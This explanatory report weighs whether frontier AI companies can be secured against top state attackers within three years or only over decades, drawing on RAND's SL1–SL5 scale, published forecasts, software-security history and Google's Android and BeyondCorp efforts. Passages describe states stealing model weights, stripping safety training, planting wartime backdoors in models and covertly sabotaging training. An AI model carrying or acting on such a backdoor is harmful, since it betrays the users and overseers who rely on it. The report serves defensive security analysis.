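# Can AI companies be secured against state intrusion within three years, or will it take decades?

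## What must be protected, from whom, and what the two views claim

Securing an AI company means protecting its advanced AI models, and the knowledge used to build them, from theft and interference. This work is a branch of information security and takes most of its tools from that field, including encryption, access controls, guarded buildings and staff vetting. This report covers the few companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models in existence. Their possible attackers range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the largest states.

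Security researchers disagree about how long it would take to secure such a company against the strongest of those services. On the three-year view, the protection, or at least the ability to switch it on, can be ready in about three years. On the multi-decade view, the protection depends on solving problems in software and organisations that decades of work have not solved, and AI companies will have these problems like everyone else. Both sides mostly use the vocabulary of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels.

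### What an AI company has to protect

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called the model weights. Producing them takes data, design work and computing, and the computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file gets the model without paying for any of this. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might infer from the file itself, and enough computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safety training.

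The size of the weights helps the defender. The file runs to terabytes, so copying it out takes time and leaves traces, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold it. Most uses of a model also don't require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind a narrow interface that accepts text and returns text.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, and found them much harder to contain than model weights. An insight may sit in source code, in a slide deck and in the heads of several researchers, and some of the most valuable ones can be explained in a short conversation. Participants in the study's workshop gave the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, as an example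 of something that could leak through an overheard phone call. Such leaks matter because better methods greatly reduce the computing a model needs. From 2012 to 2023, they halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen insight is worth less than stolen weights to a thief without computers and engineers, but it may be worth more to a thief who has both, because it carries over to every later model.

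The infrastructure that holds weights and insights also needs protection, and it is large. RAND counted five settings in which a company must guard its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and copies running on another organisation's premises. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimated that leading AI companies have up to billions of lines of code underlying their systems.

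An intruder in these systems can copy files, tamper with a model or sabotage the work. Tampering means altering a model so that it later misbehaves. Nevo described a foreign state planting a backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor would cost the company nothing in peacetime, so the company would have little commercial reason to look for it. Sabotage means damaging the training data, the model or the machines so that the work fails or falls behind. Thiergart thought sabotage was the harm most likely to grow. If AI models come to do much of the research on their successors, a few weeks' delay at the wrong moment might decide who leads, and a covert fault that slowly degrades a model could go unnoticed for a long time.

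RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of model weights. It expressly excludes the integrity and availability of models and the confidentiality of training data and source code. A company could meet the highest level, SL5, and still have training data that an intruder can poison. Nevo, the scale's first author, later used "SL5" for a programme against theft, tampering and sabotage, so the term now covers more than RAND first described.

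### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND built its scale from interviews with more than 30 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. It labels the five attacker classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". A system at a given security level, from SL1 to SL5, can hold off the attacker class with the same number.

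| Class | Roughly comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Who can mount it | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers on low-priority work | SL2: can likely thwart most of these |
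| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart these |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of priorities | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

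The dispute over timetables is mainly about the last row, OC5. An OC5 attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 attacker, along with legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. These existing investments make the usual way of pricing an attack misleading. An analyst may estimate that a web browser flaw costs $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already owns several pays almost nothing to use one of them.

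The last two classes also differ in frequency. RAND estimated that the top states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which is consistent with press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 operations are rare by definition. An AI company that reached SL4 would therefore be protected against most of the state intrusions it is likely to face, but perhaps not against the most important one.

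RAND also defined SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It described SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but wrote only that one "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system, and only for most operations.

To decide what each level should contain, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Fifteen of the vectors fall into four groups that RAND calls digital cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. Another five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining 18 involve eavesdropping and leaked emissions, physical entry (up to a military takeover), suppliers, and people whom the attacker bribes, threatens or places inside the company. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that someone had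 used it, or if several experts vouched for it. Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. They rated eight vectors infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

If general-purpose software stays insecure for decades, the first 15 vectors will stay open wherever a company relies on it. Even perfect software would leave about half the vectors on the list open. Strong defenses against one group of vectors do not make up for weak defenses against another, because each group can offer a separate route to the same file.

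The levels are cumulative, and what they demand changes in kind on the way up:

- SL1 and SL2 consist largely of good practice. A company encrypts its weights, keeps them on servers instead of laptops, updates its software promptly and pays outsiders to test its defences.
- SL3 removes the ability of even authorised staff to read the weights directly. It adds a programme against insiders and two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the file.
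- SL4 stops trusting software at critical points. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted and isolated while a machine works on them, and there are four independent layers.
- SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, allows nobody near them unsupervised, requires formal verification of key hardware components and restricts the company to software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. It has eight independent layers.

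### What RAND said about SL5 in 2024

RAND wrote of the top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Implementing every measure on the list would probably require help from the national security community. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several SL5 measures still needed development, although RAND had left out any that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. That exclusion gives the three-year view some support, since it makes the SL5 list an engineering programme, at least on paper.

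RAND did not estimate in its conclusion how long the work would take, but wrote that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". A company that needed to climb several security levels within a few years should identify the measures with long lead times and start on them at once, alongside the easier ones.

The SL5 design has a gap because it isolates the weights completely "except for production use", meaning when the model is serving customers. For production use, RAND asked for new devices, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and others use to guard encryption keys, that would let a model answer queries without exposing its weights. Confidential computing, which most of the experts saw as the best next step, was feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

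The experts behind the scale agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and had conceptual disagreements about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on the rate of output an excellent safeguard, while others considered them useless and harmful to legitimate work.

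RAND looked for reasonable compromises between these positions, so its SL5 is an informed middle estimate of what would suffice against a top-priority state operation. Nobody had tested it against one. Two people can therefore agree on every engineering schedule and still disagree on the date. An expert who thinks SL3 is enough will expect success soon, while one who thinks nothing is enough will expect it never to come. Public evidence cannot easily settle the matter, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

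### The forecasts and their dates

The published estimates are fewer and closer together than the strength of the debate might suggest. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish told an audience that some of the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, and had worked on Anthropic's security team. He credited the figure to RAND, whose interim report was then in circulation, and added that he did not know enough to judge it. He guessed the cost at about a third of an AI company's budget, but considered the problem tractable because it required no new fundamental science.

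Later that year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the race to build human-level AI, that securing weights "takes years of preparation and practice". He expected such AI in perhaps three or four years, so he concluded that a crash effort had to begin immediately. He doubted that companies could manage it alone. An unnamed security expert had told him that even after a full private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the probability of theft to single digits. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about protecting insights, because perhaps a few dozen people need to know the details of any given breakthrough, and trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour.

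Thiergart stated the three-year figure most clearly, in May 2025. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 "within the coming three years". She thought the work had to happen in one to two years and was already about three years late. She was describing how soon SL5 was needed more than how likely it was to be ready by then. She also listed reasons why the government's methods would not transfer to AI companies: many technical staff are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, strict compartments would slow research too much, and there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States.

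Nevo's proposal, also from 2025, calls for a national sprint of two to three years under the White House. Nevo wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". The sprint would develop tools for software, hardware, staff and facilities, and move from small pilot sites to full-scale data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

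These estimates point to nearly the same dates. Five years from February 2024 ends in early 2029, three years from May 2025 ends in May 2028, and three years from late 2026 ends in late 2029. Ladish's cautious five years and the task force's ambitious three therefore differ mostly in when the count starts. The larger disagreement is between these estimates and the multi-decade view. The dates also provide a simple check on the three-year view. If people still say "three years" in 2028, the predicted date will have slipped to 2031.

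In RAND's most recent assessment, from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that some protections for insights against highly capable states could still need government support and years of preparation. The slow tasks at the top level are constructing and accrediting isolated buildings, finding enough cleared staff, and setting up separate supply chains for separate compartments. More programmers would not speed these up much, because none of them is a software problem.

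### A number for the goal

None of these forecasts specifies how often a defence must hold to count as a success. One commenter gave a number on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter was responding to *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post from the weeks after OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, and wanted "state-proof" security by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold. When asked, the commenter defined this as an 80 to 90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort fails to steal the weights within two years, and equated it roughly with SL5.

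Another commenter, jbash, who once worked in formal security, answered that nobody would get 80% protection over two years against such an effort, "period". jbash had first taken "top priority" to mean a priority for the whole Chinese state, comparable to its own survival. The first commenter then narrowed it to one of the year's three highest-priority cyber attacks and quoted RAND's definition of OC5. jbash accepted the correction but still thought it was not reasonable "to expect to protect a file that's in use" for two years.

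jbash had two grounds. RAND's measures would not be enough, since they left out a number of standard spying techniques. And nobody would adopt them anyway. In jbash's experience, clients who asked for high assurance refused the only means of getting it, put in something much weaker and called it equivalent. Security of the necessary kind would "basically shut them down", jbash added in a later reply, and a company that accepted it would hand its lead to one that did not. jbash therefore preferred to work on limiting the damage after a theft, without much hope that companies would do that either.

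This is one pseudonymous practitioner's judgement, and jbash named neither the missing techniques nor the clients. But it addresses the case RAND had left open, the weights of a model in production. The point about adoption could prove right even if every SL5 measure worked as designed.

An 80 to 90% chance of holding out for two years is a weaker standard than it may seem. If the risk is the same each year, it allows a 5 to 11% chance of theft in each. A state that needs only one good model can also try more than one company. Suppose four companies hold comparable models and meet the standard, and a state mounts a separate top-priority operation against each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four hold out for two years is between 41 and 66%, well below the chance for any single company.

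### Five meanings of "secured within three years"

People who say that AI companies can, or cannot, be secured within three years may mean any of five claims. The claims differ in which attacker they concern, how much of the company they cover, and whether anything has to be running by the end of the three years.

1. SL3 across a company. The whole company can hold off criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled employees. The necessary products and methods largely exist, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged the equivalent level for insights to be within reach of an ordinary corporate structure. This amounts to security against states only for those experts who think SL3 enough against everyone.

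2. SL4. The company can hold off most of the routine operations that leading states run by the hundred. It pays in convenience and speed, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. Thiergart saw the need for coordination between industry and government as beginning one level higher, so a determined company could in principle get here by itself.

3. SL5 for running finished models in one facility. Training and research happen elsewhere, and a completed model moves into a site built to protect it. Nevo proposed pilot sites of this kind as a first step. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* holds that proven technologies suffice to build one today, provided that its users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It remains uncertain how much commercial use could survive such limits. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company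 could go on running models for users at SL5 at all.

4. SL5 for training and research. Here the protection has to cover the place where models come into being, with its changing code, its large staff and its steady flow of ideas. If it is to include insights, the measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach into private life: no remote work on protected insights, restrictions on travel, possibly living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine results from several. Both the software problem and the organisational problem of the multi-decade view apply here with full force.

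5. The option to switch SL5 on. The buildings, hardware, procedures and staff are ready, and a company or a government can activate them when a model turns out to need them. This is what the SL5 Task Force and Nevo actually promise. It is cheaper than the real thing and does not slow research in the meantime.

The fifth claim is also the hardest to check. A company could have the option to switch by 2028 and remain exposed for as long as it chose not to, and it is uncertain how long the switch would take. An intruder who copied the weights a month before the switch would still have them afterwards, and the insights that went into the model may have leaked years earlier.

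## More than fifty years of trying to secure general-purpose software

The multi-decade view rests on the history of general-purpose software, meaning the operating systems, browsers, network services and code libraries that nearly every organisation runs. Around 1970, specialists working for the American military described the main weaknesses of this software and proposed a remedy. Attackers still get in through some of the same kinds of flaw. AI companies run this software too, so their prospects depend partly on why progress took so long. If decades of serious work failed to solve the problem, three more years will probably not be enough. But if a remedy existed and few people would pay for it, a company willing to pay could do much better.

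### The early reports and the Multics evaluation

In the late 1960s, computers were beginning to serve many users at once, and the American military wanted to run secret and ordinary work on the same machine. The Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force in October 1967 to find safeguards for such systems. Its 1970 report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, is usually called the Ware report after its editor, Willis Ware. The task force treated security as a problem of designing the whole system and concluded that software safeguards alone would not be enough.

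Two years later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a specialist panel's development plan for the Air Force. The panel was mainly concerned about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and write programs to seize control of the machine. Designers of commercial systems had dismissed this threat as unrealistic, so their controls could contain accidents but not attacks.

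The panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse completely. The last requirement later led to formal verification. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system met none of these requirements. Several teams had already broken it, it suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

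The panel had little faith in repairing existing systems. In one recent case, the user and the manufacturer of a large system had made more than 250 changes to it after a successful break-in, at a cost of 10 to 15 person-years of work. A second team broke the repaired system in less than one person-week. Anderson estimated what each approach would cost the defender and the attacker:

| Approach | Cost to the defender, per system | Cost to break in |
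|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as sold | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | "Blocked" |

Nobody had yet built a system of the last kind, so "blocked" was a prediction by people who favoured that approach. The panel asked for $8 million over six fiscal years, 1973 to 1978, to build a prototype. Its full programme, including interim fixes and longer-term research, would cost about $30 million. It estimated that the Air Force was losing about $100 million a year by keeping secret work separate from ordinary work.

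The Air Force also examined Multics, the most secure commercial system of the time. Multics was a time-sharing system conceived in 1965 with security as a primary goal, and the Air Force wanted to use it at the Pentagon for both Secret and Top Secret work. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined to improve its security, saying it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, then set out to show that it wasn't. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 evaluation with a commentary on what had happened since.

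The two officers found serious flaws, but they thought their trap door, a hidden way past the protections, mattered more. They planted it in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless. Although their published report contained a hint about it, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors turned up a strange error message. Ordinary testing won't find a trap door that responds only to a secret key, because the testers don't know the key. The officers also described a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) that could insert a trap door into an operating system and into each new version of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler.

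Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was good enough for a closed environment in which everyone held a clearance, but that it would have to be rebuilt around a small, verifiable kernel for an open one. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research company MITRE began that work together. In August 1976, about four years into the six-year plan, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to all of the service's computer security work, including this project. Karger and Schell wrote that the project had been quite successful and inexpensive until then, but Schell was not a neutral judge because he had managed the Air Force's effort. Because the project ended early, it doesn't show whether two more years would have been enough.

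By 2002, other teams had built kernels of the recommended kind, including one for the VAX, a popular line of computers, and one called GEMSOS for ordinary x86 processors, but major vendors had largely ignored them. Karger and Schell judged the mainstream systems of 2002 less secure than the Multics of the 1970s. They also pointed to size, since complexity makes a system harder to secure. The whole Multics kernel of 1973 took up about 628 kilobytes, while one security module for Linux, with its example policy, took up about 1,767, not counting the Linux kernel itself. They called it "unthinkable" that another thirty years, of which about six now remain, could pass without either horrific disasters or products with effective security.

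### One class of flaw from 1972 to the present

Memory errors are an example of a well-understood flaw that has persisted. A running program keeps its data in numbered memory locations, and in languages such as C the programmer must make sure the data fit the space set aside for them. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space can hold, such as 200 characters into a space for 100. The extra characters overwrite whatever is next to that space, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who controls those characters can then take control of the program. In a related error, a program keeps using memory it has already released.

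Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) traced the first report of such flaws to Anderson's 1972 study. A good defence existed almost from the start. Multics had essentially no buffer overflows in its published history, which Karger and Schell attributed to its programming language and hardware. Its developers chose PL/I over an ancestor of C. In PL/I, every piece of text has a maximum length, and the program cuts off whatever exceeds it. The hardware also prevented data from being run as instructions, which blocks most attacks that begin with an overflow.

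The industry mostly followed Unix and C instead. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. It spread partly through a buffer overflow in a common Unix service that read a line of text without checking its length. Fourteen years later, Karger and Schell still counted buffer overflows among the most common kinds of break-in, and noted that many operating systems for x86 processors had only recently begun to stop data from running as instructions.

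Memory errors are still among the most useful flaws for attackers. Google estimated that they account for 70% of severe vulnerabilities in code written in memory-unsafe languages, according to ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development’s memory safety*. Google also estimated that they account for 75% of the catalogued flaws that attackers had used as zero-days, meaning before the software's maker had issued a fix. The second figure matters more for AI companies, because the strongest state attackers are the most likely to know of flaws that nobody else has found.

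### Why progress was slow

Every change to a program can introduce new flaws, and programs keep growing. GCOS III, at 300,000 instructions, was already too big to check, and Nevo estimated that a leading AI company had up to billions of lines of code. A 2010 analysis of the Linux kernel found that security flaws went unnoticed for about five years on average. *Security bug lifetime* (kees, 2016) updated that analysis with later data.

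Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) made a much larger measurement in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, using 5,914 flaws from 11 open-source projects. They estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and it was rising by about 43 days with each calendar year. The researchers thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that, more hopefully, they were clearing out old flaws faster than they added new ones, leaving the remaining ones older. If developers had been clearing out old flaws in this way, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape, and it did not.

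*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* is more encouraging. Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 flaws in the OpenBSD operating system over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine. They concluded that both had become more secure with age, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. They could count only flaws that someone had found, so recent releases may look more secure than they are. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, so some developers have done far better than others with similar tools.

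Old code also stays in use long after better methods exist. In a 2024 report cited by Cybersecurity Dive, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages. Even when a repair exists, many users don't install it. Synopsys, which sells code-auditing tools, found components at least ten versions out of date in 91% of the codebases it examined (Security Magazine, 2024).

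Replacing the foundations would break the programs built on them. Google sees "no realistic path" to a version of C++ with rigorous memory safety, so projects that want it have to move to another language while keeping their existing code working. Multics avoided part of this problem because its security improvements went to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Other manufacturers sold security as an optional extra, and Karger and Schell observed that many developers did not know it existed.

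Financial incentives explain much of the rest. Most buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they have little reason to pay more for it. A seller who spends heavily on security may lose customers to one who spends on features instead. Sellers also rarely pay for the damage from a break-in, because software licences usually disclaim liability. The losses fall on the customer and on the people whose data the customer held. Karger and Schell reported in 2002 that vendors said the market would not pay for high assurance, while customers said no one had ever offered it to them in a mainstream product. Microsoft began a company-wide security programme that same year, which suggests that a large seller could change its priorities once insecure software hurt its own business.

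Attackers also adapt to each new defence. Google (2024) divided the industry's past responses to memory errors into three generations. Developers first repaired flaws as they were discovered. They then added protections that make flaws harder to exploit, such as marker values in memory that reveal an overflow. Later they searched for flaws themselves, often by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. All three helped, but they did not remove the underlying cause of the errors and had to continue indefinitely. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no visible effect of modern fuzzing on how long memory errors survived in Linux, even though one fuzzing tool had led to more than 3,000 repairs there. Many of those repairs never entered the official catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Researchers did find some of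 the oldest flaws only by fuzzing the same Linux component again with better tools.

### What Google achieved with Android

Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the best evidence that a large organisation can reverse the trend. Around 2019, the Android team began shifting new development to languages that rule out most memory errors. For low-level work that had previously required C or C++, it adopted Rust, whose compiler rejects most unsafe uses of memory. The team left most of the old code in place.

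Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% in 2025, the latest year with a published figure. The Hacker News (2025) reported 223 memory errors for 2019, and ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reported 85 for 2022.

| Year | Share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors | Number of memory errors |
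|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020–2021 | Above 70% | No figures given |
| 2022 | Below 70% | 85 |
| 2023 | Lower than in 2022 | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | No figure given |

The middle column's entries for 2020 to 2022 come from the description of Vander Stoep's chart, which indicates only how each year's share compared with 70%. Google attributed the small rise in 2023 to an unusually high number of vulnerability reports that year. The number of memory errors fell by 62% in the first three years and by about 84% over five years.

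The number of other flaws did not fall as memory errors did. If the counts and percentages cover the same reports, Android had about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and was on course for about 150 in 2024. Subtracting the memory errors leaves about 70 other flaws in 2019 and 114 in 2024. More code and more searching could explain the increase, and Google noted that memory errors tend to be more severe. Still, attackers looking for other kinds of flaw had at least as many to choose from as before.

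The fall was so quick because flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. People have already found and fixed many of the flaws in old code through years of use and inspection. Once new code stops adding memory errors, the total shrinks even if nobody rewrites the old code. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch to memory-safe languages for new code. By the end, the number of memory errors had fallen sharply, although the amount of memory-unsafe code had grown.

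New Rust code adds very few memory errors. Vander Stoep estimated 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, an overflow in an image-handling library that the Android team caught before release. Rust code is also younger than most of the C and C++, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the true Rust density were 100 times higher, it would be about a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

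Android also avoided part of the economic problem, because the switch to Rust came with faster development, whereas earlier defences had usually slowed developers or their products. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Google could also set rules for its own developers, but an organisation that depends on hundreds of outside projects cannot set rules for the developers of those projects.

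The change is incomplete after six years. In 2025, the Android team was still adding nearly as much C++ as Rust, by net lines of its own code. Phones also contain software outside the main operating system. Google's researchers showed that an attacker could run code on a Pixel phone's modem over the internet. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reported that Google responded by adding a Rust component instead of rewriting the modem's old C and C++ code. According to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*, the new component handles the messages that look up internet addresses.

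### How long the old flaws last

The Android mechanism has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a codebase contains N₀ flaws of some kind and developers stop adding new ones. If the flaws have an average lifetime of L years and disappear at a constant proportional rate, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/L).

The half-life, the time it takes for half of the flaws to disappear, is easily confused with the average lifetime, L, but equals L × ln 2, or about 0.69 × L. Google's simulation used an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which means a half-life of about 1.7 years and leaves 9% of the flaws after six years. If 2.5 years were the half-life, 19% would remain.

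Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this exponential curve fitted their data well, up to lifetimes of about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. Applying the formula to their averages and to Google's gives the following estimates:

| Codebase | Average lifetime | Half-life | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years | Time until 10% are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (basis of the Chrome browser) | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 24% | 6% | 4.8 years |
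| Google's simulation | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 30% | 9% | 5.8 years |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 48% | 23% | 9.5 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 53% | 28% | 10.9 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 4.9 years | 66% | 43% | 16.4 years |

The last figure for OpenSSL is outside the range where the curve fitted well. Android came close to the simulated rate. If the average lifetime was 2.5 years and no new memory errors were added after 2019, the yearly number should have fallen to 14% of its starting level by 2024. The observed figure was about 16%, even though the team was still writing C++. Google thought its parallel work on the old code might explain why Android did better than the simulation.

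These estimates are optimistic because they cover only flaws that someone eventually found and repaired, and a state may know of others that nobody else has noticed. The estimates also measure time only until developers change the code, but users remain exposed until they install the repair. However, the rates describe past practice. A company that searched harder, deleted unnecessary code or rewrote the most exposed parts could remove flaws faster, and automated translation of old code might help if it proves reliable.

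### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company has less control over the code it runs than Google has over Android. Its software runs on operating systems, drivers and firmware that mostly come from others, and much of that code is written in C. The company can immediately stop adding memory errors to its own code, but it can't stop Linux developers or its chipmakers from adding them to theirs. Even if they did stop, about half of the existing flaws in the Linux kernel would remain after three years if they were fixed at the historical rate.

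The machine-learning software on top is much younger. Researchers write much of it in Python, which is memory-safe in ordinary use, but the heavy computation usually runs in C++ and in specialised code for AI chips. This software changes constantly as researchers try new ideas, and Google found that most flaws are in recently changed code. AI companies therefore keep adding new flaws while those in the code they inherited disappear slowly. However, young software is easier to redesign because fewer old programs depend on it.

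AI companies also have somewhat better incentives than software sellers, because a company whose weights are stolen bears part of the loss itself, while a software seller can leave most of the damage to its customers. But the AI company doesn't bear the harm that a stolen model might do to everyone else, so it may still spend less on security than the public would want. Even the Air Force, which had a direct interest in secure computers, a plan and a modest budget request, stopped the work.

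Google's results suggest that a determined company can nearly eliminate one class of flaws, memory errors, from new code within a few years, and that the old ones then decline over roughly a decade. That is much faster than the fifty-year record suggests, but it is not enough to keep out a top-priority state operation. Such an attacker can instead use a logic error, a stolen password or a trap door, and Rust does not stop a malicious developer from writing a trap door.

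Having fewer flaws still makes an attack harder, because breaking into a well-designed system often requires a flaw in each of several successive barriers. Suppose an attacker must pass three independent barriers and has a 90% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. The chance of getting through all three is 73%. If better software cuts the chance at each barrier to 30%, the overall chance falls to about 3%. This calculation doesn't apply to three services running on the same flawed operating system, because they aren't independent. A company aiming for protection within three years therefore has to assume that its general-purpose software contains flaws, and put a barrier between that software and the weights. That barrier must be small enough to check and must hold even if the software is flawed.

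## How long Google and Microsoft took to rebuild after state intrusions

Many state intrusions rely on a stolen password, a forgotten account or an internal network where every connected machine is trusted. A company can correct these weaknesses without waiting for better software, and Google and Microsoft both tried to after Chinese hackers broke in. They are the closest precedents for an AI company because both had money, skilled engineers and a strong motive to rebuild.

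### Google after Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that attackers from China had entered its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. Four weeks later, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

Like most companies, Google protected its internal services with a perimeter. Computers on the office network could reach those services directly, while computers elsewhere had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN). An intruder who controlled a computer inside the perimeter could also reach the services. In 2011, Google began replacing this arrangement with a system called BeyondCorp.

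Google's employees have given different reasons for the change. *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* (Manfra and Snyder, 2024) says Aurora led the company to redesign its internal infrastructure, though it also promotes Google's products to governments. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) does not mention Aurora. It cites staff working outside the office, contractors who needed only some services, and compromised laptops that people kept bringing inside the perimeter. Google therefore wanted convenience as well as security, and this affected how fast it moved.

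Under BeyondCorp, access depends on the user and the device, and no longer on the network they connect from. As Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) described in *BeyondCorp*, each device carries a certificate that identifies it, and a central inventory collects data about it from more than 15 sources. The system uses these data to assign the device a level of trust. A high level might require an encrypted disk and the latest security updates, while a laptop without a critical update might reach only the services that can repair it. Each internal service requires a minimum level, and a gateway in front of the service checks the user and the device before letting a request through.

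Google built the new network alongside the old one and moved devices across gradually. It began with a simple inventory and an access policy that copied the old rules, so that nothing would break. It then put certificates on all devices and set its network equipment to check them. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that this layer alone took years, and that several more years passed before Google could use the inventory to decide which network a device should join. Meanwhile, Google moved its web applications behind a gateway and installed a simulator on employees' computers that recorded what the new network would have blocked. Once the web applications were behind the gateway, an automated process moved more than half of all devices within a year. Google later made the new network the default at one site after another, with exceptions for people whose work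 was not yet compatible with it.

More than half of the devices had therefore moved by mid-2017, about six years after the project began. Two years later, Tishbi and colleagues wrote that most of the basic work had taken several years and that Google was still refining the system.

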